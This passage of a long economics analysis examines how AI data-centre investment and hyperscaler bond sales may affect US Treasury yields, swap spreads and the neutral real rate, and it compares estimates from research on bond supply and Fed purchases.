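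Even a perfect fit would be weak evidence for or against Yardeni's argument. De Vere and colleagues expect all the kinds of AI supply they discuss to make Treasuries more expensive relative to swaps. That makes sense for swapped loans, and for banks that stop issuing and therefore stop receiving fixed. It is less obvious for an ordinary Amazon bond. If a pension fund sells Treasuries to buy one, as Yardeni supposes, Treasuries should get cheaper relative to swaps, just as they would if the government had borrowed more. The test can therefore detect the effect of swaps, but its users would tend to mistake the effect Yardeni describes for that of a bigger deficit.

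### What else moves the gap

AI borrowers are new to the swap market, where other forces have been moving the gap between swap rates and Treasury yields for years. Hanson and colleagues estimate that changes in customer demand and in how much dealers can supply have contributed about equally to those movements since 2009.

A bank's capacity to supply swaps depends heavily on the leverage rule, which makes large dealer banks hold capital in proportion to their total exposure, however safe it is. The requirement used to be 5%, so a dealer that held $1 billion of Treasuries against its swaps needed $50 million of capital for them, and wanted a wide enough gap to make that worthwhile. In November 2025, the same quarter as the $50 billion of swaps in the Dallas estimate, US regulators finalised a looser rule. It took effect in April 2026 and lowers the requirement for the largest banking groups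 to about 3.5% to 4.25%, or roughly $35 million to $43 million in this example. A looser rule, or the expectation of one, should narrow the gap, just as data-centre owners paying fixed would. After the 2024 election, for example, hedge funds bet heavily that Treasuries would outperform swaps because they thought the Trump administration would get Treasuries exempted from the rule, according to the Risk.net article *Trump tariffs turn swap spreads into 'pain trade'*. Fears about tariffs then drove bond yields up, and Treasuries did worse than swaps.

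The Federal Reserve can move the gap either way. The U.S. Treasury's *Minutes of the Meeting of the Treasury Borrowing Advisory Committee* (2026) reports that bond dealers expect the Fed eventually to own only Treasuries, with shorter maturities than it holds now. Private investors would then have to hold more long Treasuries, which should widen the gap. But they would also have to absorb the mortgage bonds the Fed no longer owned, and mortgage investors often hedge by paying fixed on swaps. Hanson and colleagues think this hedging is a major influence on the demand for swaps. More of it would narrow the gap, and the effect would look very much like that of AI borrowing.

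In Khetan and colleagues' model of the British market, a 20% increase in pension funds' and insurers' demand to receive fixed lowers swap rates by 11 basis points relative to government bond yields. A comparable fall in American pension funds' demand could therefore narrow the gap between swap rates and Treasury yields even without hedging by data-centre owners. British swap users mostly keep to one range of maturities, with companies and banks at the short end and pension funds at the long end. If the American market is similar, data-centre owners who fix their rates for ten years or more are entering a part of the market where few other customers pay fixed, so a modest number of them could have a noticeable effect.

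Measuring against the term premium removes some of this noise, but not the effects of changes in bank rules or mortgage hedging that coincide with the AI boom. De Vere and colleagues therefore call their result "indicative" of supply from outside the Treasury market. They don't estimate how many basis points this supply has added to Treasury yields. PIMCO later looked at swap spreads around individual bond sales, which largely avoids the problem because bank rules seldom change on the day a company such as Meta sells a bond.

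The Dallas article came out on 10 February 2026, before Amazon's record bond sale in March and the heavy borrowing of the summer. Anyone repeating its test on newer data will have to account for how companies hedge, which may be changing. Becker (2026), in *Swap spread swings push US corporates to rethink locks*, reports that companies planning bond sales are considering a switch from swap-based locks to more expensive Treasury-based ones because swap spreads have become volatile. A swap lock pushes up the swap rate and narrows its gap with the Treasury yield. With a Treasury lock, the company's bank shorts Treasuries, which widens the gap, so the same AI bond sale would look like extra government borrowing.

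## How AI investment can raise real interest rates without any bonds

AI companies could push up Treasury yields without selling any bonds, because building data centres takes electricians, turbines and chips. An economy already working near its limits can supply more of these only if others use less. A higher real interest rate is one way this happens. It leads some households to save more and some firms to shelve plans for factories or warehouses, which frees workers and materials for the data centres.

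Economists describe the real interest rate as settling where the amount people want to invest equals the amount they want to save. If firms want to invest more at every rate and desired saving doesn't rise to match, the rate has to go up.

The five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion on capital investment in 2025, according to Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*. The $777 billion that analysts expect from the hyperscalers in 2026 is about $400 billion more, or 1.25% of a US economy of roughly $32 trillion. Imagine that investment and saving were both 22% of GDP before this increase, at a real rate of 2%. Imagine too that each extra percentage point on the real rate makes other firms cut investment by 1.5% of GDP and makes savers put away another 1%. Each point then closes a gap of 2.5% of GDP, so the rate has to rise by half a point:

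rise in real rate = 1.25 ÷ (1.5 + 1.0) = 0.5 percentage points

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Real interest rate | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| Extra AI investment | 0 | 1.25% of GDP |
| All other investment | 22% of GDP | 21.25% of GDP |
| Total investment | 22% of GDP | 22.5% of GDP |
| Saving | 22% of GDP | 22.5% of GDP |

The two responses are invented, and even if they are right, half a point is probably too much because savings cross borders. If savings moved freely, the $400 billion would draw on those of a world economy nearly four times as large as America's. The same arithmetic would give a rise of about 13 basis points everywhere instead of 50 in the United States. Haver Analytics, an economic data company, expects the world's pool of saving to stay broadly fixed while the claims on it grow, which would push up the real rate.

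The argument also holds only if the economy is fairly busy. If many builders are out of work, data-centre spending raises their incomes and they save part of the increase, so saving rises along with investment and real interest rates needn't change much. Thomas Urano of Sage Advisory, quoted by Reuters in June, compared the spending to a federal stimulus package. The comparison fits because stimulus also raises interest rates more in a boom than in a slump.

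### Paying with cash

In this account, how the companies pay for their investment matters little. A company with $10 billion of cash holds it in Treasury bills, bank deposits and money-market funds, all of which are ways of lending to somebody else. If it spends the $10 billion on a data centre, it stops lending that money. Its suppliers can lend out what they receive, but the economy still has $10 billion more investment that saving has to match.

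Companies can also withdraw savings from the market by paying less to their shareholders, who would have reinvested some of the money. In a May commentary on Advisor Perspectives (2026), PIMCO expected the hyperscalers' capital spending to reach nearly $690 billion in 2026, or 94% of their operating cash flow, up from 40% in 2023. That implies cash flow of about $730 billion. At the 2023 share, capital spending would be about $290 billion, leaving about $400 billion more for buybacks, dividends and financial assets.

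Company filings give little sign that hyperscalers are selling Treasuries to pay for chips. Alphabet's quarterly report (2026) shows that its available-for-sale government bonds rose from $49.5 billion at the end of 2025 to $74.8 billion at the end of June 2026, though some of these may be foreign because the category covers all government bonds. Nearly all of the increase was in cash equivalents, which are very short-term holdings. Alphabet had been issuing both bonds and shares, and it seems to have kept some of the proceeds in these holdings until it needed them.

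A company that holds the proceeds of a bond sale in this way hasn't yet used up any saving, because it is lending out what it borrowed. If bond sales raise yields, yields should rise when Alphabet borrows or when investors learn that it will. If investment is responsible, they should respond instead to the spending or to news about it.

Microsoft, which sold no bonds in 2026 by Brill's account, looks more like a company paying from its own funds. Its short-term investments fell from $64.3 billion in June 2025 to $46.2 billion in March 2026, while its cash rose by about $2 billion (Microsoft 2026). The balance sheet doesn't separate Treasuries from other investments, but even if the whole $18 billion had been Treasuries, Alphabet added more government debt than that, and the sum is tiny compared with federal net borrowing of around $2 trillion a year. The money that companies no longer pass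 on to shareholders is much larger than the value of any investments they have sold.

### Telling the two accounts apart

If bond sales are what raises yields, hyperscalers could relieve the pressure by selling shares instead, or by borrowing for five years, as Bessent suggested. Neither would help much if the cause is the investment itself, because a data centre uses the same labour and materials however its owner pays for it. Investment would also raise the real yield on every kind of debt, including that of governments whose investors never buy hyperscaler bonds.

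| Evidence | If bond sales raise yields | If investment raises yields |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Yields rise when companies announce surprisingly large bond sales | Yields rise when companies announce surprisingly large spending plans |
| Treasury yields and swap rates | Treasuries get cheaper relative to swaps if investors sell them to buy AI bonds | Both rise by about the same amount |
| Foreign yields | The effect is largest in the currencies the companies borrow in | Real yields rise worldwide |
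| Parts of the Treasury yield | The term premium rises | Expected real short-term rates rise |

Jonathan Hill of Barclays told Reuters that the rise in real yields was consistent with an AI investment boom. The rise fits the rival explanations just as well, so it is little help in choosing between them.

Splitting the rise into expected short-term rates and the term premium should help more. But even if the whole rise came from expected rates, that wouldn't clearly support the investment explanation, because investors who expected the Federal Reserve to fight inflation from an oil shock would also have raised their forecasts of short-term rates.

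Foreign yields don't settle the matter either. When the thirty-year Treasury yield reached about 5.3% in August, yields in Europe, Britain and Japan had also climbed, according to Advisor Perspectives. A worldwide shortage of saving would produce this pattern, but so could the large deficits many governments were running. Brooks also points out that long yields have been rising across much of the rich world for several years. Hyperscaler spending can hardly explain the early part of that rise.

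Brooks's finding that American companies were still net savers in early 2026 bears more directly on this account than on Yardeni's. If companies were absorbing the nation's savings, they should be net borrowers, as they were around 2000. But interest rates depend on changes in saving as well as on its level. If the corporate surplus falls from 2% of GDP to 1%, companies are still net savers, but the funds available to everyone else have fallen by 1% of GDP. Brooks has shown that the shift is smaller than in the dot-com boom, which leaves room for a modest effect.

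PIMCO accepts that AI capital spending may be raising real rates, but finds little evidence that the companies' bond issuance is responsible. These positions are compatible because investors may have known for months that Amazon would build the data centres, so they may learn nothing new about investment when it sells bonds to pay for them.

### The argument over the neutral rate

If AI keeps real rates higher for years rather than months, the neutral rate will have risen. In a May column for Reuters, Mike Dolan described a growing consensus that this will happen and cited a Goldman Sachs estimate of $7.6 trillion of AI capital spending over five years. The Institute of International Finance, a trade association for banks and investors, said a successful AI boom would raise desired investment relative to saving, and warned markets not to assume a return to the very low real rates of the 2010s.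 Barclays reached a similar conclusion in its annual study of shares and bonds.

Brookings' *What next for r* presents a paper by the economist Lukasz Rachel that estimates the size of this effect. In his model, the neutral rate falls by half a percentage point by 2050 if past trends continue, mainly because ageing populations save more and low productivity growth discourages investment. In one of several upside scenarios, AI raises productivity as much as many experts expect, which could instead raise the neutral rate by perhaps one percentage point over five years.

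Part of the effect comes from lower saving. Silicon Continent's *r without g* argues that faster productivity growth would make young workers richer relative to retirees, and the young save less. It adds that AI should increase the supply of assets, because higher expected profits make companies more valuable and data centres need so much investment. With more assets and less demand for them, prices fall and returns rise.

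Dario Perkins of the research firm TS Lombard is less sure, as Dolan reported. He found that estimates of the neutral rate have tracked workers' share of national income, which has been falling. If AI shifts more income to the owners of capital, who tend to save more of it than workers do, the extra saving could offset the extra investment. Perkins thinks the talk of permanently higher bond yields is probably wrong unless workers' share recovers. He expects workers to regain some of that share through politics, whereas Barclays expects automation to keep reducing it.

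PIMCO has its own doubts about the link between productivity and the neutral rate. In July, on Advisor Perspectives, it contrasted AI with the technology boom of the late 1990s, when productivity and estimates of the neutral rate rose together. Income gains were widespread in that boom, but share prices now suggest that the gains from AI will go to a narrower group. Households that fear for their jobs may also save more as a precaution. In a later commentary, PIMCO suggested that heavy investment demand could eventually give way to higher productivity, allowing easier financial conditions without inflation. In that case, the construction boom could raise real rates for a few years but not permanently.

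### Why the prospect of fast growth should raise rates

There is another route from AI to higher real rates, and it doesn't even require a data centre. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. In a common textbook model:

real rate = impatience + (risk aversion × expected consumption growth) − an allowance for uncertainty

With a typical risk aversion of 2, the real rate rises by two percentage points if people come to expect one percentage point more growth every year. Uncertainty lowers the real rate because people save more when they don't know what is coming. Fear that AI will kill everyone should raise it, because people have no reason to save for a future they don't expect to see.

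The evidence is mixed on whether growth and real interest rates move together. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) cites several studies that found a modest or even negative relationship. It also cites newer work by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, who compared medium-term rates across countries and found a positive one.

### What yields did when new models came out

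Andrews and Farboodi reasoned that a major model release gives investors news about AI progress, so Treasury yields should react if investors think AI might transform the economy. According to MIT Sloan, the original version of their study used 15 release dates between January 2023 and December 2024, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and DeepSeek. Averaging over many releases reduces the influence of other events, such as the failure of Silicon Valley Bank, which happened around the time of one release.

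*What Does the Market Really Think About AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) reports that ten- to thirty-year yields typically dropped by more than 10 basis points around a release and stayed lower for weeks.

Although a fall of ten basis points per release sounds plausible, Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, calls the total a puzzle. Together, the releases of 2023 and 2024 would have lowered long Treasury yields by 1.5 percentage points, when the average yield was only about 4.25%. In the textbook model, a fall that large would require investors to have cut their forecasts of annual consumption growth by 0.6 to 3 percentage points. It is hard to believe that they became so pessimistic while forecasters were coming to expect general AI sooner.

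Björkegren responded by adding the models that the first study had mostly left out, open-weight models such as Meta's Llama, which anyone can download and run. His sample had 24 closed releases and 23 open ones. From 15 trading days before a release to 15 days after, yields fell by a median of roughly 10 basis points for closed models and rose by a median of roughly 10 for open ones. Together these changes came to about zero, so the cumulative puzzle largely disappears. But open and closed models use similar technology, so it isn't obvious why bond investors should react to them in opposite ways. He suggests that open models may lead more firms to seek credit for their own AI investment, which would fit the saving and investment account, but he doesn't test this.

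Andrews and Farboodi revised and extended their study in July 2026. It now covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025 at four labs whose leading models are all closed. They also sorted the releases using Metaculus, a forecasting website. They counted a release as good news about progress if the median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved closer around that date, and as bad news if it moved further away. There were 17 good-news releases and 13 bad-news releases.

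They used three tests to see whether the yield changes could be due to chance. One replaced the real release dates with random dates from the same year, 5,000 times. Another kept the dates and shifted the yield data backwards and forwards by up to 199 trading days. For each of these tests, the table gives the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if releases had no effect, after correcting for the number of bonds examined.

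| Releases | Random dates, 15 days either side | Random dates, 30 days | Shifted yields, 15 days | Shifted yields, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.9% | 13.2% | 8.0% | 15.0% |
| Good news about progress | 0.7% | 4.0% | 3.0% | 12.0% |
| Bad news about progress | 97.6% | 74.4% | 100% | 100% |

The remaining test compared two rankings of the releases, one by how far the Metaculus forecast moved and one by how far yields moved. The more the forecast date moved closer, the more yields tended to fall. Over 15 days either side of a release, a link that strong had a 0.3% probability of arising by chance, but over 30 days the probability was 44.1%.

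The fall in yields is therefore concentrated around good news, and the evidence for it is fairly convincing over the shorter window. The fall remained when the economists controlled for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news. Under the textbook model, the average release implied a fall of about 0.05 percentage points in expected annual consumption growth.

There are still reasons for doubt. Thirty windows of 61 trading days add up to more than 1,800 days, in a period with only about 800, so a typical day falls into two windows. The regression can separate the effects of different releases only by assuming that they add together. Nvidia's share price showed no clear reaction, which is strange if the releases changed investors' views of AI enough to move the Treasury market. Björkegren, using a different sample, found that the direction of the Metaculus forecast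 made no meaningful difference.

PIMCO avoided the overlapping windows by looking only at release days. It followed the real interest rate that markets imply for a five-year period starting five years ahead, a common stand-in for the neutral rate. From January 2023 this rate rose by about 100 basis points overall, according to Advisor Perspectives, but on 43 release days it fell by a combined 100 basis points. The average fall was a little over 2 basis points per release day, small enough that other news on a few of those days could strongly affect the total.

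### How good news could lower yields

Yields can fall even when investors expect AI to succeed. Caleb Maresca of New York University built a model in which the people who price safe bonds are not the ones who gain most from AI. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the risk-free rate in his model falls to near zero even as growth rises from 2% to 11%. PIMCO makes a similar point about households that fear for their jobs. Andrews and Farboodi estimated that changes in uncertainty played very little role, but their calculation treats the country as one average consumer, so it leaves out the risk of losing a job to another part of the economy.

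Hanno Lustig, with Kung and Paron, offers a different explanation in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. Faster growth raises tax revenue much more than it raises federal spending, which makes government debt safer. They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of annual productivity growth would lower Treasury yields by about 70 basis points if markets fully priced it in. In their data, the ten-year yield fell by 9 basis points over the fifteen days around a release, which would require investors to raise their growth forecasts by only about 0.01 percentage points. PIMCO found that a lower term premium accounted for around half of the fall in long yields, which fits this explanation reasonably well. AI could therefore be lowering the government's borrowing costs by making its debt safer, while also raising them in other ways.

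These studies are evidence against the view that AI progress in itself raises Treasury yields, but they are weaker evidence about the effect of AI investment. An impressive new model should encourage companies to build more data centres, and yields fell anyway, so any effect of investment demand must have been small or outweighed by something else. But Andrews and Farboodi chose model releases partly because they have less to do with company finances than earnings announcements, where hyperscalers usually reveal their spending plans. Their sample also ends in December 2025, before that spending was due to double in 2026.

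## How large an effect earlier research on bond supply predicts

Economists have rarely measured how much corporate borrowing raises government bond yields, but they have often measured how yields change when the government sells more bonds or the Federal Reserve buys some. Those results give a prediction of AI debt's effect that doesn't depend on what yields did in 2026.

The amount to test is $360 billion of ten-year equivalents, De Vere and colleagues' upper figure for the year's AI bond sales. Most of the research measures debt as a share of GDP. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes budget forecasts for Congress, expects federal debt held by the public to reach 101% of GDP in fiscal 2026, according to American Action Forum's *Highlights of CBO's February 2026 Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026). American Action Forum's *CBO Projects Troubling Long Term Budget Outlook* puts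 that debt at $32.1 trillion.

GDP = $32.1 trillion ÷ 1.01 = $31.8 trillion

AI debt as a share of GDP = $360 billion ÷ $31.8 trillion = 1.13%

### Why more risk should mean higher yields

The usual theory comes from a model by Dimitri Vayanos and Jean-Luc Vila. Some investors in the model, such as pension funds that need thirty-year bonds, want one particular maturity. Others, called arbitrageurs, will buy any maturity that pays enough, but they dislike risk. *Supply and demand and the term structure of interest rates* (Greenwood, Hanson and Vayanos, 2024) says the model's key assumption is that the bond market is partly cut off from other markets. Arbitrageurs therefore have to absorb any extra bonds, and they want a higher return for doing so.

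Greenwood and Vayanos (2013), in *Bond Supply and Excess Bond Returns*, work with a simpler version. Apart from a second term for the risk that supply itself changes, it comes to this:

extra return on a bond = risk aversion × variance of short-term rates × the bond's duration × total duration the arbitrageurs hold

The extra return is what investors expect to earn beyond the short-term rate. The total duration is the sum of each bond's amount multiplied by its duration. If the arbitrageurs hold the equivalent of $2 trillion of ten-year notes and have to take on another $100 billion, the total rises by 5%, and so does the extra return they want on every bond they own. A Treasury note that used to pay an extra 80 basis points now has to pay 84. The formula doesn't depend on who sold the new bonds, which is why people apply it to bonds issued by Amazon as well as by the Treasury.

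A bond's yield rises by the average increase, over the bond's life, in the extra return that arbitrageurs demand. If they want another 20 basis points a year for two years and nothing more after that, a ten-year yield rises by only about 4 basis points. The effect of AI debt therefore depends on how long investors expect it to remain outstanding.

Greenwood and Vayanos tested the theory on Treasury data from 1952 to 2007. They multiplied each payment the government owed by the time until it was due, added up the results and divided by GDP. When this measure was one standard deviation higher, the yield on a bond of about twenty years was 40 basis points higher. The effect on returns was stronger after periods when arbitrageurs had lost money, as the theory predicts. Many other things change slowly over fifty years, which is a weakness of such long samples, but Greenwood and Vayanos found broadly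 similar results for 1916 to 1940.

### What the Federal Reserve's purchases did

Between 2008 and 2014 the Fed bought trillions of dollars of Treasuries and mortgage bonds, which took interest-rate risk away from investors. AI companies give investors more of that risk when they sell bonds. *The Effect of the Federal Reserve's Securities Holdings on Longer-term Interest Rates* (Bonis, Ihrig and Wei, 2017) reports that the Fed's holdings grew from about $330 billion to $2.8 trillion of ten-year equivalents. The paper's model implies that this lowered the ten-year term premium by about 100 basis points, or roughly 4 basis points for every $100 billion.

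At that rate, $360 billion of AI debt would raise the ten-year yield by about 15 basis points. But the economy was much smaller then, at about $19 trillion in late 2016, and $100 billion was a bigger addition to what investors held. Adjusting for the size of the economy lowers the prediction to about 9 basis points.

That estimate relies on an earlier model from *Term Structure Modeling with Supply Factors* (Li and Wei, 2014). Li and Wei fitted the model to monthly data from March 1994 to July 2007, before the Fed began its purchases. They found that extra Treasury supply worth 1% of GDP, in ten-year equivalents, raises the ten-year yield by about 10.2 basis points. Applying this to AI debt worth 1.13% of GDP on the same measure gives 1.13 × 10.2, or about 11.5 basis points.

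Li and Wei then applied the model to the Fed's second round of purchases (QE2). The Fed bought $600 billion of Treasuries, which removed about $400 billion of ten-year equivalents, or 2.7% of GDP at the time. The model estimated that this lowered yields by 26 basis points, or by 19 if investors expected the Fed to sell the bonds within five years. The smaller figure implies that AI debt would raise yields by about 8 basis points.

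Before building the model, Li and Wei ran a plain regression of the term premium on the same supply measure and found no effect. The margin of error was about 6 basis points either way for each 1% of GDP, so the result is hard to reconcile with an effect of 10 basis points. They warn that such regressions can mislead, because supply changes slowly and tends to move with other things that affect yields. They did find an effect when they measured supply by the face value and average maturity of the debt instead. Still, the estimate of 10 basis points depends a good deal on the structure of the model.

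Other economists added up the moves in yields when the Fed announced its purchases, or used regressions. For QE2 alone, the estimates that Bonis and colleagues list range from 12 to 55 basis points, or 3 to 14 for every $100 billion of ten-year equivalents. Scaled to today's economy, these would give between 5 and 23 basis points for AI debt. John Williams, then president of the San Francisco Fed, gave a middling figure in a 2013 speech quoted in Wrightson's *Estimates of LSAP Rate Impact*. He said that each $100 billion the Fed spent lowered the ten-year yield by 3 or 4 basis points, which is nearer 5 per $100 billion of ten-year equivalents. In today's economy, his estimate gives about 8 basis points for AI debt.

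The Fed's purchases may overstate the effect of ordinary changes in bond supply. Greenwood and Vayanos point out that announcements of Fed purchases can also carry news about future interest rates and can come when arbitrageurs are short of capital. Research reported by MNI found that ten-year yields moved little on average in response to Fed news over the whole period. Bond prices rose on that news only early in the first round of buying and briefly before the second.

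### What federal debt does to long-term rates

The effect of government debt on interest rates is hard to measure because deficits grow in recessions, just when the Fed cuts rates. A simple comparison can therefore make borrowing appear to lower rates. Thomas Laubach of the Federal Reserve dealt with this by comparing the CBO's forecasts of debt five years ahead with the long-term interest rates that markets implied for the same date. By then, any current recession should be over. Apollo's *Studies quantifying the impact on long-term interest rates* (2025) gives his result as a rise of 3 to 4 basis points for each percentage point of GDP in added debt, and lists an IMF estimate of 2 to 3.

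The CBO uses an estimate of 2 basis points, based on research that Schafer (2024) extended through 2023 in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Debt and Long-Term Interest Rates*. The Mercatus Center argues that this estimate is 2 or 3 basis points too low.

Part of the disagreement is statistical. In *How sensitive are interest rates to higher federal debt?*, Plante, Richter and Zubairy found that Laubach's method gives only 0.7 basis points on data running to 2025. The method relies on interest rates staying closely tied to expected inflation, and they no longer are. When they instead compared changes in rates with changes in forecast debt, the estimate rose to 3 basis points, about three-quarters of which came from the term premium.

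*The Causal Effect of Debt on Interest Rates* (Bhatt, Diercks and colleagues, 2026) estimates the effect of government borrowing on yields from two run-off votes in Georgia that decided control of the US Senate in January 2021. Investment banks expected the Democrats to spend another $900 billion, nearly all of it borrowed, if they won both. Betting odds implied about a 50% chance of that, so the Democrats' victory raised expected borrowing by $450 billion, or 2.1% of GDP. The ten-year yield rose about 10 basis points within a day.

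Some of that rise was expected inflation. After removing it, the economists estimated that each 1% of GDP added 2.6 basis points to the ten-year real yield and 4.0 to the ten-year real yield that market prices implied for five years later. The first figure could fairly easily be due to chance (p = 0.11), while the second is less likely to be. The test is clean because the presidency and the House were already settled, and the Democrats' Senate majority was too thin to pass much besides a budget bill. But it covers only one event, when short-term rates were near zero.

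The Treasury announces the size of each auction about a week ahead. In *Treasury Supply Shocks*, Bi, Phillot and Zubairy (2026) measured how Treasury futures moved in the half-hour around these announcements between 1998 and 2025. They took a fall in futures of all maturities as news of more debt, and a fall in long futures relative to short ones as news of longer-maturity debt. News that eventually raised debt by 1% of GDP lifted the ten-year yield by 1.7 basis points at first and 2.8 at the peak. The effects were stronger and lasted longer when federal debt was growing fast, as it is now.

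### From 3 to 12 basis points

All the federal-debt estimates are well below those from the Fed's purchases, partly because they are based on dollars of debt rather than ten-year equivalents. The Treasury sells about $4.8 trillion of notes and bonds a year, which carry as much interest-rate risk as roughly $2.9 trillion of ten-year notes. At that ratio, AI debt worth 1.13% of GDP in ten-year equivalents carries as much risk as ordinary Treasury notes and bonds worth almost 1.9% of GDP. The last column of the table makes this adjustment, which is rough and probably overstates the effect of AI debt, because some of the effect of federal debt has nothing to do with duration.

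| Estimate | Basis points per 1% of GDP | Effect of AI debt | Adjusted for maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bi and colleagues | 1.7–2.8 | 1.9–3.2 | 3.2–5.3 |
| Schafer, for the CBO | 2 | 2.3 | 3.8 |
| Plante and colleagues | 3 | 3.4 | 5.6 |
| Laubach, in Apollo | 3–4 | 3.4–4.5 | 5.6–7.5 |
| Bhatt and colleagues | 2.6–4.0 | 2.9–4.5 | 4.9–7.5 |
| Mercatus Center | 4–5 | 4.5–5.7 | 7.5–9.4 |
| Bonis and colleagues | 7.7 | 8.7 | Not needed |
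| Li and Wei | 7.0–10.2 | 7.9–11.5 | Not needed |

If AI bonds affect the market exactly as Treasuries do, a year of AI bond sales should raise the ten-year Treasury yield by roughly 3 to 12 basis points. Only the highest estimate of QE2's effect implies a rise of more than 20 basis points. The ten-year yield rose by roughly 60 basis points between March and August.

The effect on the thirty-year yield is harder to predict. Greenwood and Vayanos found larger effects on longer bonds, but Bi and colleagues found the largest effects at maturities of five to ten years. If AI bonds mainly affect Treasuries of similar maturity, the thirty-year yield should rise most, because hyperscalers sell so many of their bonds at that maturity.

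The $360 billion may also be too low. At the same multiplier, the later Wall Street estimate of about $400 billion would be $480 billion of ten-year equivalents. Data-centre owners' swaps might add another $200 billion a year, if the anecdotal figure of $50 billion a quarter is right. Using the higher estimate and including the swaps would nearly double the prediction, to between 6 and 22 basis points.

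### Why a corporate bond may count for less

These predictions assume that a corporate bond carries the same interest-rate risk as a Treasury of the same duration, but it usually carries a bit less, along with more credit risk. In a recession, Treasury yields tend to fall while credit spreads widen, so the corporate bond gains less than its duration suggests. In a recovery, it tends to lose less. The lower interest-rate risk reduces the predicted effect on Treasury yields.

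They also assume that investors treat corporate bonds and Treasuries as substitutes. Arvind Krishnamurthy and Annette Vissing-Jorgensen found in 2012 that when federal debt is low relative to GDP, Treasuries trade at a high premium to corporate bonds rated AAA, the top grade. Investors apparently pay extra for Treasuries because they are safe and easy to sell, and pay more when they are scarce. Issuing more Treasuries therefore raises the government's yield in two ways, by adding interest-rate risk and by making safe assets less scarce. An Oracle bond adds interest-rate risk but doesn't make safe assets less scarce. This also lowers the estimate, though less for a company as safe as Microsoft.

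Bi and colleagues found the same pattern in their data. After news of more federal debt, yields on AAA corporate bonds rose, but by less than Treasury yields. This helps estimate how corporate borrowing affects Treasury yields, because in the two-bond model an extra billion dollars of Treasuries raises the corporate yield by exactly as much as an extra billion of corporate bonds raises the Treasury yield. If that holds in practice, the effect of very safe corporate bonds on Treasuries is above zero but below the 1.7 to 2.8 basis points in the table. The effect of weaker borrowers' bonds is less clear. Yields on BAA bonds, the lowest investment grade, rose more than AAA yields, perhaps because investors also became more worried about default.

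Li and Wei found that one kind of non-government debt, mortgage bonds, affects Treasury yields about as much as Treasuries do. Mortgage bonds worth 1% of GDP raised the ten-year yield by almost 10 basis points. But these bonds have an explicit or implicit government guarantee, and Li and Wei left corporate bonds out of their model.

If interest rates rise, the owner of an Amazon bond loses money, but Amazon's shareholders gain because the company has locked in a low rate. A pension fund may well hold both the shares and the bond, in which case part of its risk cancels out. Taxpayers gain in the same way when Treasuries lose value, but they don't buy bonds because of it. How far this reasoning applies is debatable, since a bond fund owns no shares and can't count on the gain.

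The other reason is that companies choose when to sell bonds. Li and Wei say that corporate bond sales respond to interest rates even from week to week, whereas the Treasury sticks to its schedule. Robin Greenwood, Samuel Hanson and Jeremy Stein found that, over longer periods, companies issue more long-term debt when the government issues less, and vice versa. If hyperscalers' thirty-year bonds made long-term borrowing more expensive, other companies should have switched to shorter debt. That would fit PIMCO's finding that these other companies sold unusually few thirty-year bonds in early 2026.

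This response by companies lowers the estimate, but by more for some methods than others. The federal-debt studies measure effects over years, so they should already include some of the response. Studies of the Fed's purchase announcements measure yields before companies have had time to react, so they probably overstate the lasting effect. The finding also raises doubts about how much AI companies' borrowing itself pushes up yields. If hyperscalers borrowed for thirty years partly because long bonds were scarce, some of their borrowing relieved a shortage that would otherwise have held long yields down.

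Most of these corrections lower the estimate, while the swaps and the extra borrowing raise it. Around 5 basis points seems a reasonable guess for 2026, and an effect of 20 would require nearly everything to favour Yardeni's argument.

### Five years at $300 billion

A few basis points a year could add up. The table extends the forecast that Ma reported, $300 billion of bonds a year from the top five hyperscalers, across 2027 to 2031. It assumes that they repay nothing and keep the same mix of maturities, so each year adds $360 billion of ten-year equivalents. It also assumes that GDP grows by about 3.8% a year, because the CBO's forecast that a $3.1 trillion deficit will be 6.7% of GDP in 2036 implies a $46 trillion economy that year. The last two columns use 3 and 10 basis points for each 1% of GDP, close to the ends of the adjusted range.

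| Year | Total ten-year equivalents | Share of GDP | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $0.36 trillion | 1.1% | 3 basis points | 11 basis points |
| 2029 | $1.08 trillion | 3.0% | 9 basis points | 30 basis points |
| 2031 | $1.80 trillion | 4.7% | 14 basis points | 47 basis points |

Plante and colleagues found that a 1%-of-GDP increase in the forecast deficit raises long-term rates by 14 to 17 basis points. This is much more than the effect of a one-off increase in debt of the same size, because deficits tend to persist. As a rough check, treating $300 billion a year of borrowing as part of the deficit gives about 13 to 15 basis points, close to the low estimate. That excludes SpaceX, which JPMorgan expects to raise $375 billion of debt from 2026 to 2030. This would add an average of $75 billion a year, or a quarter, to the $300 billion.

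Yields could rise before 2031 because, in Li and Wei's model, today's yield responds to all the supply that investors expect, although more distant supply counts for less. For the high estimate, their formula implies that the ten-year yield would rise by about 25 of the 47 basis points as soon as investors believed the forecast. If they came to believe it during 2026, AI debt could have raised yields that year by more than that year's bond sales alone would have, and later sales would add less.

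The total could stay below the figures in the table for two reasons. First, the bonds' remaining maturity shortens as they age, so a ten-year bond sold in 2027 carries little more than half as much risk by 2031. Second, the companies may stop borrowing once their free cash flow recovers, which Brill expects by 2029. If they sold no bonds after 2028, the total would peak at about 2% of GDP, with a predicted effect on Treasury yields of 6 to 21 basis points.

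The effect on yields also depends on how much other companies borrow. The whole stock of US corporate bonds grew by 4.2% in the year to June 2026, hardly faster than the 3.8% annual growth the CBO expects for the economy. Investors were therefore holding little more corporate debt relative to GDP than before, even during the AI boom. This makes a large rise in yields from corporate borrowing less likely, although AI bonds may still have had an effect, since the stock would have grown more slowly without them.

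Demand for bonds can grow too. Somogyi, Wallen and Xu (*Treasury Auctions and Long-Term Bond Yields*, 2025) point out that long-term government debt in the main rich-country currencies rose from $2.8 trillion in 1994 to $18.7 trillion in 2021, nearly three times as much as output did. Ten-year yields fell by about 5 percentage points over the same period. The extra supply presumably still pushed yields up, but savers' growing demand for long bonds outweighed it. Demand may not outweigh supply again, and long-term yields have risen sharply since 2022.

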